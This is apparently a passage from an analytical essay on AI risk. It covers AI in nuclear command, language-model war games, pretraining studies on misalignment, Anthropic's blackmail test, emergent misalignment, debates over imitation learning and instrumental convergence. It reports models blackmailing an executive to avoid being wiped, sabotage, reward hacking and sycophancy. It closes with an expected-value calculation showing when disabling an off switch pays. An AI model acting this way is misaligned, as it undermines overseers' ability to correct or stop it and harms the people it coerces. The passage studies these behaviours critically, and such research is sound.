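The objection that warheads have no goals removes one reason for dismissing AI's goals, but it doesn't give us a reason to fear them. Klare goes too far in the other direction when he declares that superintelligent AI is not a tool for human purposes at all. That claim also needs evidence about AI itself. Kluth more carefully asks what happens to the old metaphors when AI models themselves become players. The first half of the original argument still holds. States built the most destructive weapon they could and used it, and that is no less alarming if AI has goals of its own.

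### Where AI enters nuclear decisions

Armed forces are starting to use AI in work that could inform decisions about nuclear weapons. According to the Los Angeles Times, researchers at the RAND Corporation concluded in 2025 that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of strict safeguards in command and control. They added that this could change if AI became part of the chain of decisions or gained unauthorised access to it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use the weapons.

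These pledges cover the final decision but not the information behind it. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists could find no standing guidance in the Pentagon on whether and how AI should enter nuclear command and control. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes him and adds that it is getting harder to keep nuclear targeting decisions separate from conventional ones.

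Slovic and Lin (2026) give the fullest recent account of this danger in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that current systems could help bring about a nuclear war without launching a weapon, recommending a strike or intending any harm. Leaders already struggle to grasp what a nuclear war would mean. People's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, which Slovic and Lin call psychic numbing, and immediate aims such as saving troops crowd out remote ones such as avoiding famine. AI adds warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can digest them. Some will be false, and even accurate ones can mislead. In one example, an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official reads this as possible preparation for an attack.

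Slovic and Lin illustrate this numbing with a survey experiment on nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read that the United States could win a ground war with Iran, or could end it sooner, with no further American deaths, by a nuclear strike on a large city. Of those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 percent preferred it to continuing the war, as did 27.6 percent of those told it would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both strikes together, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent, but support for a nuclear strike of either size rose to 40 percent, apparently because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate.

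These numbers also support the worry about humans better than Hiroshima does, because they show that many people today would endorse deliberate nuclear use. But they come from members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and a president in a crisis may think differently. The experiment did not involve AI, so it did not test the plausible argument that AI would make numbing worse.

A real incident comes closer. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to examine intelligence about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts, and its output wrongly identified the ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard report, which officers treated like any other. Armed personnel were ready to board and aircraft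 were in the air when officials looked more closely and stopped the operation. This account comes from Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which draws on CNN's reporting. That article and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) both note that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

Biddle thinks this episode deserves more attention than rogue AI because it happened under human supervision and could have led to extinction. The supervision is the more important reason. Extinction was several steps away, since China would have had to respond with force and both sides would then have had to keep escalating. The episode is also poor evidence for misuse, because the analyst wanted to know what the ship was carrying, and an AI that did what the analyst wanted would have given the answer or admitted that it didn't know. This was a malfunction that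 people failed to check, and there is no sign of an objective behind it. As in 1983, somebody noticed in time.

AI could raise the danger of nuclear war even if it made no mistakes. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. An AI that combined satellite images, drone feeds and social media posts might locate a country's weapons so well that the country feared losing them all in a first strike. That country would then scramble to restore the balance by any means available, according to an analysis published by the World Economic Forum (2018). This risk is structural, because it arises without anyone misusing the AI or losing control of it.

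Leaders could also misuse AI to back up nuclear threats, which depends on the machine doing what it is told. A nuclear threat is often hard to believe because carrying it out would invite ruinous retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to an automated system in advance can no longer back down, which may make the threat more convincing. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on more than 100 sitting British members of parliament and more than 1,000 citizens. In the scenario, Russia attacks Estonia and threatens NATO with a nuclear strike if it intervenes. Some participants read that humans controlled the strike, and others read that a machine would launch it if it detected NATO forces.

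Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports that, with the automated threat, citizens were over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons, and members of parliament were about 9 percent more likely to support withdrawing from Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their position, but even a small advantage could tempt a government to build such a system or pretend to have one. The threat would then also depend on a machine never mistaking a harmless event for an attack, with no one in Petrov's position to overrule it.

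### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Futurism reports that Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford University, has heard military commanders ask for help that could draw on all of a war game's results during a crisis. Researchers have therefore tested what language models recommend. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play the leaders of invented countries. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

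In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a more detailed game for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words rather than numbers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

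In every game at least one side made nuclear threats or gestures. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 used them in all of its games with a deadline but in only 17 percent of those without one. All-out nuclear war happened only three times, once because Gemini chose it. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

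The game's rules may have pushed these numbers up. Payne sometimes replaced a model's action with a random "accident" to imitate the confusion of war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from such accidents, after it had chosen severe but lesser steps. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that the accidents could only escalate the conflict, and only once a game had reached the nuclear level. Every game also ended with a winner, which may reward boldness. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario. The study also covered only 21 games, in which the models were playing fictional roles.

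Jensen and colleagues ran a simpler and much larger test in August 2026. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Eight models answered every version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

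Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of its escalation answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Averaged across models, threats and use together came to 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Differences in nuclear doctrine may justify some of that gap. The test had no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more warlike than experts would be. It also left out options such as private talks or asking for more information.

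The two studies seem to conflict, since GPT-5.2 was tested in both and looks far more restrained in the larger one. Different ways of counting explain part of the gap. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and even a 2 percent chance of nuclear use in each turn adds up to about 28 percent over a game, though that is still well short of 64 percent. The rest probably comes from playing against an opponent who hits back, while positions get worse and a deadline approaches. Real crises have these features too, so the calmer answers to single questions offer limited reassurance.

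Neither study shows a model pursuing a goal of its own. The models answered as the leader or adviser of a state because researchers asked them to, and their choices may reflect human writing about strategy. The results are more relevant to a well-meaning official who consults a model under pressure. In the larger test, the five runs of an escalation prompt matched only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, which an official who asked only once would not see.

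## Whether AI picks up harmful human tendencies from its training data

Language models, unlike warheads, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which records greed, cruelty and the pursuit of power. Many people conclude that AI will turn out like us.

"Turning out like us" can mean three things. A model may be able to describe a vice, as a novelist can. It may act out the vice when a situation calls for it. Or it may have the vice as a stable tendency that appears in many unrelated situations, including some where nothing prompts it. A model that describes cruelty well may never be cruel, and one cruel act in a staged scene doesn't establish a stable tendency toward cruelty.

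### What each claim needs as evidence

We can find out whether a model can describe a vice by asking it. Any leading model can explain how extortion works, but we can't infer from this how the model would behave, any more than we can infer a detective's conduct from his knowledge of poisons.

To test whether a model will act on a vice, researchers have to place it in a scenario where the vice would help it achieve a goal, let it choose, and repeat the scenario with the details changed. Whether the model is only playing a part matters less when it is an agent, because an agent's words operate real tools. For example, if an agent sends a threatening email, the email can frighten its reader even if the model was only continuing a story.

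Showing that an AI has a stable tendency takes much more evidence. The behavior would have to recur across unrelated tasks, under different names and roles, after further training, and when nothing suggests that the AI is being tested.

Saying that a model "inherits" deception from human writing is a claim about what caused it. A model could instead learn to deceive mainly because deception earned rewards in reinforcement learning. To show that the training data are responsible, researchers have to change the data, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting models. This is expensive because it means pretraining several models from scratch.

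### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*, and they call it the first controlled study of its kind. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The baseline learned from ordinary web text. For another version, they removed documents about AI and those that showed other non-human minds in a bad light, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. These documents made up about 9 percent of the pretraining text.

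The remaining two versions learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up roughly 1 percent of the training data. Other language models wrote these news articles, research papers, stories and film plots, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices. The AIs behave badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

Each version then answered 4,174 questions in the role of an AI assistant. Every question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers had produced no documents for the other 1,503, so that they could check whether any effect extended beyond the situations in the training text.

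| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices where invented documents covered the situation | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The versions differed mainly in the text about AI they were trained on, so the experiment is good evidence that such text affects behaviour. Examples of AI behaving well cut misaligned choices by four fifths, while examples of AI behaving badly raised them by only six points and made no difference in new situations. The starting rate of 45 percent is hardly evidence of a consistent preference for misconduct, since choosing between the two actions at random would give 50 percent.

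The best-behaved version of the model was trained on all the ordinary web text, including stories about machines that kill. It was also trained on additional documents, many of which described an AI considering a harmful action and then rejecting it. It behaved far better than the version trained on almost nothing about AI. Training on descriptions of misconduct therefore did not lead to misconduct, which is a reason to distinguish the ability to describe bad behavior from the tendency to engage in it.

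Tice and colleagues then gave all four versions the same post-training. When given an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the version with good examples chose it 9 percent of the time. The version with extra bad examples also ended up better than the baseline, which is hard to explain if models simply inherit the behaviour in their training data. Early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to identify and correct. But when the bad documents came late in pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

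The models only had to choose between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task with tools and opportunities to misbehave. Models of this size can't carry out such tasks. The researchers could afford only one training run per version, and their post-training left out the reinforcement learning that leading companies now rely on.

The evidence has a bigger gap on the claim about human vices, because the experiment varied only what the models read about AI. All four versions were still trained on ordinary human writing about swindlers, tyrants and torturers. The results suggest that models pick up behavior from what people write about machines, but they don't show whether models also pick up the harmful ways people treat one another.

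### The blackmail test

In June 2025 Anthropic published the best-known demonstration of a model showing a human vice. VentureBeat reported that its researchers put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated workplaces, where the models could read company emails and act without approval. One scene was set at a fictional firm called Summit Bridge, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The model's instructions gave it a goal, which in one version was to serve American interests. It could learn from the emails that an executive named Kyle was about to have it wiped and was having an affair.

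Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle stopped the wipe. The highest rate was 96 percent, according to Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Anthropic later attributed that figure to Claude Opus 4.

By the test that separates misuse from an AI's own doing, the blackmail was not misuse. The fictional company wanted American interests served but had not asked for blackmail, and an obedient system would have used legitimate means or accepted the shutdown. But researchers had built the scenario to make blackmail tempting. They put the threat and the compromising secret in one inbox, and a colleague's honest attempt at persuasion had already failed. The 96 percent rate therefore doesn't show how often an agent in an ordinary office would resort to blackmail. The models were also playing a part that researchers had written, like the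 models that led invented states through nuclear crises.

### Where Anthropic looks for the cause

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give three possible explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training for good conduct might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other abilities, such as programming, might have made the model more ruthless as a side effect. The third possibility is that safety training didn't cover situations like this one, so the model acted as pretraining had taught it to expect an AI to act. They think this last explanation is largely right. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the training for good conduct consisted of conversations without tools, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model is an agent with an email account.

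Several tests support this view:

- The researchers ran a smaller version of the post-training on a smaller model. The rate of misconduct fell slightly and soon levelled off, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. That training was failing to remove the behaviour, but it wasn't causing it.
- They took a scene that tempts the model to sabotage cancer research and changed only the name of the AI in it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often under other, randomly chosen names than under "Claude", though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude.
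- They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of invented stories in which an AI behaves well, followed by ordinary conversations. It misbehaved much less than a model that had skipped the stories, although none of the stories was written to resemble the test scenes.
- They put several versions of a small model through reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better behaved kept their lead.

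The name test is especially informative because the temptation stayed the same, so the difference must come from the character the model was playing. Safety training had tied good conduct more firmly to "Claude" than to AIs in general. Under another name, the model apparently drew on older expectations about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

In a post on X quoted by Gulf News, Anthropic made a stronger claim, blaming the blackmail on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". This goes somewhat beyond what the tests show. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but they might have outweighed a tendency that came from somewhere else. The missing experiment is to pretrain a Claude model without the evil-AI text and see whether it still blackmails anyone. The closest existing evidence comes from the filtered model that Tice's team trained, which chose misaligned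 actions less often than the baseline but was far too small to run an office inbox.

The explanation that misconduct spills over from other training has also been tested less well than the others. In the reinforcement-learning test, the researchers used tasks that reward harmlessness, which they expected to reduce misconduct. That test can't show what happens when developers reward an agent heavily for finishing its work. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training that encourages cheating.

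### Remedies, and what a zero means

Researchers first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 runs in which the model avoided misconduct. They selected these from runs on tens of thousands of Claude-generated scenes much like the tests. Average misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the training examples also included reasoning about why the misconduct would be wrong, it fell to about 3 percent.

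A less direct dataset of 3 million tokens worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenes that resembled the tests. In it, the AI gives careful advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, such as how to settle a copyright dispute, but never faces a dilemma itself. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its "constitution", the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

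In another experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. Those models also learned from human writing, so training on human data does not make blackmail unavoidable. But a zero on one test is limited evidence, because training on near-copies of the test can remove the behavior it measures and leave the underlying tendency in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero after training on scenes that resembled the test, yet it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

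Later models may also have been trained on descriptions of the test. Kutasov's team experimented on models pretrained before Anthropic published the test, because those models could not have encountered the scenario in pretraining. Even in one fixed scenario, a model that behaves well in all of *n* independent runs could still plausibly have a true misconduct rate as high as 3/*n*. After a thousand clean runs, that is about three failures in every thousand.

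Another result suggests that the good character is partly superficial. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude believes than when they asked what "you" believe. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other kinds of misconduct in newer models from several companies and found some in simulations. They warn that a search for failures can't show how common failures are, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

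### Blackmail as ordinary bargaining

Anthropic's explanation depends on stories about machines. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) suggest a much broader source. They see blackmail as the extreme end of a range of everyday human bargains, so in their view a model that learns how people deal with one another also learns blackmail.

According to the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory, people relate to one another in four basic ways: they share within a group, defer to authority, take equal turns, or trade at a price. Blackmail combines the pressure of authority with trade, since one side imposes terms and names a price for its silence. Ultimatums, debt traps and a monopolist's take-it-or-leave-it contracts combine them too, with less extreme pressure. Treaties and trade disputes, which fill a good part of the written record, often work the same way.

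On this account, models are usually helpful because most human dealings are peaceful and most writing reflects that. When the stakes are high, one side holds a secret and there is no easy way out, models become more likely to reproduce the patterns people follow in such conditions. Post-training changes how readily each pattern appears but deletes none of them. Sornette and colleagues compare this to human self-control, which often fails under stress, and expect safeguards on AI to be similarly fragile. They do not claim that a model that can represent blackmail will always commit it.

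This is the best version of the argument that AI inherits human vices, because it doesn't require malice or any change in the model's goals. It also explains why the same model can be pleasant for months and then coercive in one bad scenario. But it describes how a model acts out a vice, and gives no reason to expect a stable tendency.

This explanation has two weak points. The written record contains many condemnations of blackmail as well as examples of it, and a model that learned how people bargain should also have learned that most people in Kyle's office would never have sent the email. The name test is a more serious problem. If the structure of the bargain produced the misconduct, changing the AI's name should have made little difference, but it made a large one. The situation clearly matters, since Claude also misbehaved under its own name, but the character the model takes on matters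 too.

### Narrow training with broad effects

A different line of research, by Jan Betley and colleagues, comes closer to showing a general tendency. They released their first results in 2025 and published them in Nature in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security holes. The original model rarely wrote such code, but the retrained one did so more than 80 percent of the time. On selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the retrained model's answers were also misaligned, against none for the original, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. It responded to a request for philosophical reflections by writing that AI should enslave humanity, and some of its advice on other matters was harmful or violent.

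Researchers found that bad behaviour can spread from one task to another in several leading models, including one from Alibaba. They call this emergent misalignment, and how it happens remains unclear, according to Nature Asia.

Insecure code contains nothing about enslaving people, so the model must have learned the connection earlier, plausibly from human writing. In stories and news reports, people who secretly sabotage others' work tend to be bad in other ways too. If a model is trained on thousands of examples to produce sabotage, a generally malicious character fits those examples better than an honest programmer does, and such a character is also hostile to humanity.

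This explanation is still a conjecture, but a result from Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fits it. They recorded the activity inside a model as it read a test question, before any narrow training, and used it to predict, to some extent, how badly the model would answer that question after the narrow training. What a model has learned earlier therefore seems to affect where the damage appears. They also report that the misalignment affected some questions much more than others.

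Of all the evidence, emergent misalignment comes closest to showing a stable harmful tendency, because the model gives harmful answers in unrelated situations where nobody has asked for harm. Yet about four in five answers to the selected questions were acceptable, and the tendency appeared only after researchers trained the model on bad examples. GPT-4o may have learned to link sabotage with cruelty from human writing, but that writing did not make it cruel before the researchers' additional training.

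Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on better text would protect it and found that it did not. They also point to later work in which emergent misalignment arose under realistic training conditions, so it is a practical problem for companies whose training data contain rewarded tricks that nobody has noticed.

### Whether a good imitator of humans would be safe

Human data may also be a source of safety, because people have rarely tried to take over the world and have never wiped themselves out. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend this view for imitation learners, which are systems trained to act as a human would. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would let humanity die out. An AI that did both would be imitating humans very badly, which training discourages.

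Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One of these, from the writer Gwern Branwen, is close to Anthropic's worry about science fiction. In Branwen's scenario, an imitator comes to treat its own outputs as the opening of a story about a superintelligence and continues the story to its usual end, in which the machine takes over. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator would continue the story as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They can write a character who does it, but the character's plan would fail in reality. This reply seems right about world conquest, but it doesn't rule out blackmail, because plenty of human authors can write an effective threat.

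David Krueger noted in 2019 that "achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would". A learner that prefers simple rules might therefore adopt the first, more ruthless rule. Cohen and Hutter answer that the learner has to account for all its data, which include many people who get tired and settle for good enough. A system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human planning from perfect planning.

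Vasco Grilo (2024) had shared an earlier version of the paper on an online forum, where the discussion focused on its weakest step. Matthew Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe but rejected the reasoning. He argued that no human has ever ruled everyone because none has been able to, so history contains no evidence about what people would do with that ability. Barnett thinks some would certainly use it to subjugate the rest.

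Grilo answered that very few people even want power on that scale. Someone who receives ten million dollars will normally invest it and live well rather than gamble it for a chance at ten trillion. An AI that imitated people well would likewise stop gathering power long before it came close to controlling the world. There would also be many such AIs at once, each growing gradually, so none could easily overpower the others. Human extinction would be even less attractive, since people often want power to win praise, and nobody would be left to give it.

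Barnett was not persuaded. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without others' broad consent, provided they could get and keep it.

Neither of them has data on this, but Barnett has the stronger argument about control. A model learns from everyone's writing, and its circumstances can lead it to act like the ambitious tenth of people as well as the contented rest, as changing its name did in Anthropic's experiment. Many rulers have kept extending their power until somebody stopped them. The claim about extinction holds up much better, because even most tyrants want subjects. If both points are right, a faithful imitator of humans with vast power would be more likely to become a despot, which is bad but better than extinction, than to kill everyone.

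Barnett expects imitators to be safe because they will not be very powerful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that nothing suggests pure imitation would make a model more capable than the people it imitates. But imitators could still be powerful through speed and numbers. A million copies of a competent person, working day and night, would be a formidable organisation even if no copy were a genius. Barnett also thinks that relying on weakness alone to keep AI safe is unsound in the long run.

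The largest limitation of Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, as they state plainly, is that it covers only imitators. They do regard reinforcement-learning agents that plan over the long term as an existential danger. Current systems are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive base model.

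The penalty grows as the agent's behaviour departs from what the base model would predict. If the base model gives an action the probability *q* and the agent takes it every time, the penalty is proportional to −log *q*, which is about 6.9 units for a one-in-a-thousand action and about 13.8 for a one-in-a-million action. The agent gains by taking the action if the reward is larger than the penalty. A careful predictor of people never rules out strange behaviour completely, because its data covers only part of what people do, so the penalty for strange behaviour stays finite and is sometimes low. Cohen and colleagues show that for a base model of this kind the penalty is not a reliable way to control an agent. Any safety that human data provides can therefore weaken as developers add rewards.

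### Whether human kindness comes with the data

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone, accept that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say this hardly helps. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on their book's website, they compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, rather than all of Shakespeare's works, and correcting the typing errors. The chances improve astronomically, but the monkeys still won't produce the act.

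A model learns facts about kindness because they help it predict the next word, but this does not guarantee that it will aim for what people mean by kindness. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a more advanced AI to pursue a complicated mixture of goals that its training happened to produce. Human concepts might be part of that mixture without leading to anything a human would want. They think caring about people in exactly the right way is a very narrow target.

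The monkey analogy makes the case look stronger than it is, because monkeys type at random, while training corrects a model at every step. Training on invented stories about decent AIs made models behave better in situations the stories never mentioned. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these are small changes in systems that people can still inspect and retrain, and that the hard question is how much of the improvement would remain once a system became far more capable than the people who train it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives that reply some support, because it behaved well in situations close to its training examples and worse in situations far from them.

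Their argument also counts against the idea that AI inherits human vices. If learning the word "kindness" doesn't make a machine kind, then learning the word "spite" doesn't make it spiteful. Someone who accepts their view should expect a dangerous AI to be strange rather than wicked, and should not blame human nature for the danger.

### Which worry an inherited vice would support

Suppose the strongest form of the inheritance claim is true, and a model has acquired a desire to dominate from human writing. A hospital manager asks the model to fill next week's night shifts, and it threatens to expose a nurse's debts unless she works on Sunday. The manager didn't want this, so the harm is the AI's own doing.

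People who say that AI will be dangerous because it resembles us are describing a danger from the AI's own tendencies, and a remedy would have to change the AI itself. Their claim therefore doesn't support fearing misuse of AI more than its own goals.

Training on human data also makes misuse more dangerous, because a model that has learned to write fraudulent letters can write them for a swindler. But if the model had harmful tendencies of its own, the swindler could rely on it less, because a model inclined to blackmail might blackmail the swindler.

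If AI picks up harmful tendencies from its training data, they would be easier to reduce in one respect, because developers choose that data. Tice's team got most of the improvement by adding good examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, though the models scored a few points lower on tests of general ability. The team acknowledges that someone could use the same method to make a model worse. Tendencies that arise because training rewards success would be harder to remove this way, since a developer who wants a capable agent can't stop rewarding success.

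## Why an AI's objectives could be dangerous even if nobody misuses it

Rewarding an AI for success could be dangerous even if the AI had learned nothing bad from people. The argument has five premises. People will build capable systems that pursue goals. Training will not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intended. Greater intelligence will not correct a bad goal. The same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for very different goals, a claim called instrumental convergence. Finally, a capable enough system could use those means to take control of society. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form between 2007 and 2014, before anyone had built a language model like today's.

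### Why developers build systems that pursue goals

Customers pay for results, and getting results often means changing course. If an airline cancels a flight, a booking program with a fixed script stops, while an agent whose goal is to get the traveller to Rome by Friday looks for a train. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the economic value of goal-directed systems among the usual reasons to expect them, before she criticises the overall case for existential risk from AI. She also lists the possibility that training may produce such systems unintentionally.

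Companies already sell AI agents, which have objectives at least for the length of a task, although advanced AI may be possible without goals. Some researchers think it is. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, cites Eric Drexler's view that systems without goals are both possible and desirable.

A goal's scope matters more. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a goal closed-ended if its content limits it in time and space, as with "have fun tonight", and open-ended if it has no such limits, as with "maximize pleasure". Raising a company's profits is open-ended, unlike repairing one program, and a company has an obvious interest in an agent that never stops trying to raise them. They expect incentives like this to produce open-ended goals in advanced AI, and much of the later argument depends on that forecast.

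### How training can install the wrong goal

Developers can reward only what they can measure, and this proxy often differs from what they want. Bales and colleagues describe an AI that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which seemed a reasonable substitute. The AI learned to steer the boat in circles, repeatedly collecting points instead of winning. The pharmacy agent that closed orders without checking them had the same fault.

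Human approval is also a proxy. Holden Karnofsky, in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, imagines a judge who rates an AI's answers and is sometimes wrong. If the judge holds false beliefs about 5 questions in every 100, an AI that always answers truthfully earns 95 good ratings, while an AI that tells him what he already believes earns 100. The five extra good ratings all reward deception. Karnofsky sees a similar problem when companies penalise misconduct by AI agents. They can penalise only what they detect, so training may reward harmful steps that nobody noticed.

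An AI can also develop a wrong goal when its reward is exactly right, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a 2022 experiment that Bales and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. The AI learned to pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When the researchers moved it to a setting with no monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this now wasted effort. The goals "collect shields when there are monsters about" and "collect shields" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward could not steer the AI towards one rather than the other.

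A better scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behavior, whereas the shield collector needed training in places without monsters. Developers can add every situation they think of to an AI's training, but they can't safely include one in which the AI really could overpower the people supervising it.

These failures did no damage outside a game. They show that training can produce an objective nobody wanted, but not how often this happens in leading models or whether the resulting objectives are open-ended. Developers have some influence over the outcome. For example, invented stories about decent AIs improved models' conduct even in situations the stories did not cover.

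### Why intelligence does not guarantee good aims

Franzen hoped that an AI intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also value it. Bostrom denies that this is guaranteed. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at finding the means to an end. Chess programs have become more intelligent in this sense, progressing from weak amateurs to players far better than any human, but their objective is still checkmate.

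Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum post about their paper, one of them describes the argument as combining orthogonality with the claim that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon accept that orthogonality might hold for skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. But they think an AI could threaten humanity only if its intelligence also included the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. They expect such a system to seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep its original goal.

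Bales and colleagues answer that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such change of heart. They add that an AI needs only to be very good at tasks that help it gain power, such as developing weapons or making money on the stock market, to pose the danger. Both replies seem sound, so Franzen's guarantee does not hold.

Orthogonality is still only a claim about which goals are possible, and it tells us very little about which goals AI systems will actually have. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whose criticism Bales and colleagues discuss, notes that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain the goals that these systems develop. Because orthogonality only removes a reason to expect good goals, the reason to expect bad ones has to come from the faults of training.

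### Why different goals favour the same means

In a passage quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), Omohundro reasons that a chess machine built to maximise its expected winnings has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it can't win games while unplugged. If it predicts that a roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, quotes a similar passage from Bostrom, in which an AI whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate threats to itself. It might cooperate with people for years and then turn on them once it expected to calculate more decimals without them.

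A small calculation shows how a system can have an incentive to disable its own off switch. Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to the system and failing is worth 0, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected value is 0.80. If it disables the switch, with a 5 percent chance that someone catches and stops it, its expected value is 0.95. A system that chooses the option with the higher expected value will disable the switch. If the chance of being caught rises to 20 percent, the two options are equal, and above that the system does better by leaving the switch alone.

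Disabling its off switch improves a system's chance of finishing its task whenever discovery is less likely than a shutdown, whether the task is making tea or curing malaria. But the length of the task matters. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that someone switches the system off, a one-day task carries a 1 percent risk of shutdown, so disabling the switch isn't worth a 5 percent chance of discovery. Over a hundred days, the risk of shutdown grows to about 63 percent, and disabling the switch is easily worth that chance. This is one reason why open-ended goals are more worrying than short tasks.

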